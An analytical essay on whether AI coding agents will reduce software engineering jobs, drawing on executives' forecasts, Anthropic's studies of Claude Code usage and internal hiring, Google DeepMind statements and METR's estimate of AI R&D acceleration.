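Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described both a mild outcome and a severe one. According to Fortune (2026), he suggested in May that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "expands to be 100% of what people do" and people become about ten times as productive. In June, he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

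Software engineers who become ten times as productive will all keep their jobs only if customers buy ten times as much software. For that to happen over five years, purchases would have to grow 58% a year.

Forty years ago, Fred Brooks argued in *No Silver Bullet* that no tool would bring a tenfold improvement. Better tools can remove the difficulty caused by clumsy ones, but not the difficulty of working out exactly what the software should do. Even perfect tools could bring a tenfold gain only if difficulty caused by clumsy tools made up at least 90% of the work. For Amodei to be right, either that share must be very high or agents must also learn to do much of the specifying.

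Agents have begun to make some of the decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model classified the decisions in each session as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. That fits the sandwich model, but the agent still made about 30% of the planning decisions.

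People were also increasingly using the tool for work other than coding. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while sessions spent deploying, configuring or monitoring software rose from 14% to 21%. The latter work is part of delivery, the layer that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be hard to automate. The study excludes non-interactive use, in which people presumably steer the tool less.

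Agents have done worse when the decision requires a new idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and most engineers are never asked to invent one. The result may also soon be out of date, since the time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measure are doubling every 3.6 months.

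### Forecasts that have come due

Several people at AI companies have made forecasts precise enough to check. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, according to The State of AI. Two months later he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Dominguez 2026, *The Agent Workforce Kit*). AI Productivity lists later predictions by Anthropic staff, and TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* includes one by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

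| Made in | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 and nearly all by March 2026 | Late; above 80% at Anthropic itself in May 2026 |
| Spring 2025 | Scott: AI generates 95% of code within five years | Not due until 2030; Google has reached 75% |
| May 2025 | Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years | Not due until 2030 |
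| November 2025 | Adam Wolff, an Anthropic engineer: software engineering is "done", maybe by mid-2026 | Wrong |
| January 2026 | Amodei: models may do most or all of engineers' work in six to twelve months | Not so far; the period ends in January 2027 |

Forecasts of how much code AI would write have been more accurate than forecasts about jobs. AI's share of Google's new code has tripled from 25% in 2024, while the number of US software developers has hardly changed. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to employment. In July 2026, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market, according to Fortune.

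The optimists have been harder to prove wrong because they seldom give dates. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that mass layoffs won't come, but they don't give a time frame. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does publish dated forecasts, but it has already had to lower its forecast for developers twice.

A prediction's failure to come true within six months or a year is also weak evidence about the next five years. Yourdon, for example, was right about Indian competition but years too early.

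### Inside Anthropic

If agents were about to shrink the profession everywhere, the first signs might appear at the companies that build them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that in August, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. This does not mean that output rose sixfold, because an agent's hour is not worth a person's hour and one engineer can run several agents at once.

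Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that the number of code changes per engineer has risen fivefold in about six months. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the output of Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, but some of his colleagues disagree. If he is right, the labour in each unit of work has fallen by at least half, which is not far short of 60%, in much less than five years.

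Anthropic has nevertheless tripled in size and employs more technical staff than before, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The technical share of all employees fell from 61% to 56%, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构* (2026). If both changes cover the same period, the number of technical staff grew by a factor of about 2.75.

Because of this growth, Anthropic probably employs more junior engineers than it did in early 2025, even though their share of technical employees fell from 21% to 14%. For comparison, 21% of 100 people is 21, while 14% of 275 is 38. But juniors' share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and a new graduate's chance of getting one of the company's openings has dropped sharply.

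The number of jobs at Anthropic is rising steeply, but agents have displaced some jobs in the sense that the company would have hired more people without them. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

Some of the extra output is work that nobody would have done before. Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic* reports that in an earlier internal study, from December 2025, such work made up 27% of the tasks that employees did with Claude. They did 27 extra tasks for every 73 they would have done anyway, an increase of 37%. That would offset a 27% fall in the labour per task, but not a 50% fall. The rest of the demand for engineers came from the growth of the business.

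People are still the slow part of the process. Agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for someone to answer. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites an estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week. Someone who read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of it. Much of this text is presumably not code, but engineers who are responsible for their agents' work can't check it by reading everything.

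Hochstein, who writes about software failures, also notes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. More code changes don't necessarily make a better product. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters wrote much more code. But engineers did not adopt agents at random times, so some of the difference may have had other causes. Agents' code was deleted or reversed no more often than people's, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

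Anthropic sells these agents, and it published the report shortly before an expected stock market listing, when investors would like to hear that its product is transforming the company. Researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

The bigger problem is that few employers are growing like Anthropic. Suppose a bank needs 3% more software each year, and agents halve the labour needed per unit of software over five years. By the end, the bank needs 42% fewer engineers to produce 16% more software. The same tools could therefore produce a hiring boom at an AI company and a long decline in engineering jobs at the bank. The bank would probably take longer to halve the labour, though, because it has old systems, strict rules and staff with less experience of agents.

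### Google DeepMind and an outside check

In October 2026 Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. The technology site Decrypt reported that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The 88% is less reassuring for engineers than it sounds, because a change that someone steers for two minutes counts the same as one that takes a person all day.

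A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements suit the company, because the first reassures people who fear that AI development is escaping human control and the second advertises its models.

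METR, which had more access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get, estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning. The estimate concerns the speed of research rather than the number of engineers, but it matters for employment because faster progress would push a given cut in labour towards the left of the growth table, where output has the least time to catch up.

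### If other people do the work

The profession could also shrink while software work grows, if people in other jobs direct the agents. One Anthropic salesperson spent three or four hours building a dashboard that had previously been far beyond their abilities, according to 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026).

Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers and 20,000 office workers who don't program. Agents then let each office worker spend 2% of the week, or 48 minutes, making small tools. Together, the office workers spend as much time on this as 400 full-time engineers. If the number of engineers falls to 700, the total time people spend on software still rises by 10%, even though the official count of engineers falls by 30%.

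Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions suggests that people outside the profession can use agents to produce some kinds of software. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Managers did slightly better than software workers. Knowledge of the problem made more difference than occupation. Across all kinds of sessions, novices at the task succeeded 15% of the time, while everyone from intermediate level up succeeded 28% to 33% of the time. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

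The small gap between occupations doesn't mean that an accountant could replace an engineer, because people choose their own tasks, and an accountant's script is probably simpler than an engineer's payment system. The study also measured success by signs within the session, such as passing tests, and did not track what happened to the code afterward.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that agents will shrink the profession. They distinguish engineers who supervise agents from people who "vibe code", accepting whatever an agent produces. In one set of coding sessions that open-source developers volunteered, vibe-coded changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes written by people alone, though the volunteers may not be typical. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that supporters of the older programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL each promised that ordinary workers would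 soon write their own software, but the hard part turned out to be judgement and accountability rather than syntax.

Spreadsheets are a partial exception because they let millions of office workers automate calculations without a programmer. But the number of programmers kept growing, perhaps because people who build small tools later want larger ones that they can't maintain themselves.

Engineering may remain a separate occupation because engineers are answerable for the software. Vredenburgh and Wong report that a database manager told Vredenburgh and Meyer that "the ultimate output is my responsibility", and that other coders worried that colleagues would stop seeing them as experts. A salesperson whose dashboard shows the wrong figure can fix it or go back to the old spreadsheet, but a bank is unlikely to let the same person change the program that moves its customers' money.

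Engineers can also take over other people's work. Anthropic has seventeen engineers for every product manager, the person who traditionally decides what a team should build, and the ratio has been rising. Hochstein had expected it to fall, because ideas about what to build should become more valuable when code is easier to produce. One explanation is that engineers now make more of those decisions. If other companies follow, product managers could lose jobs to agents before engineers do.
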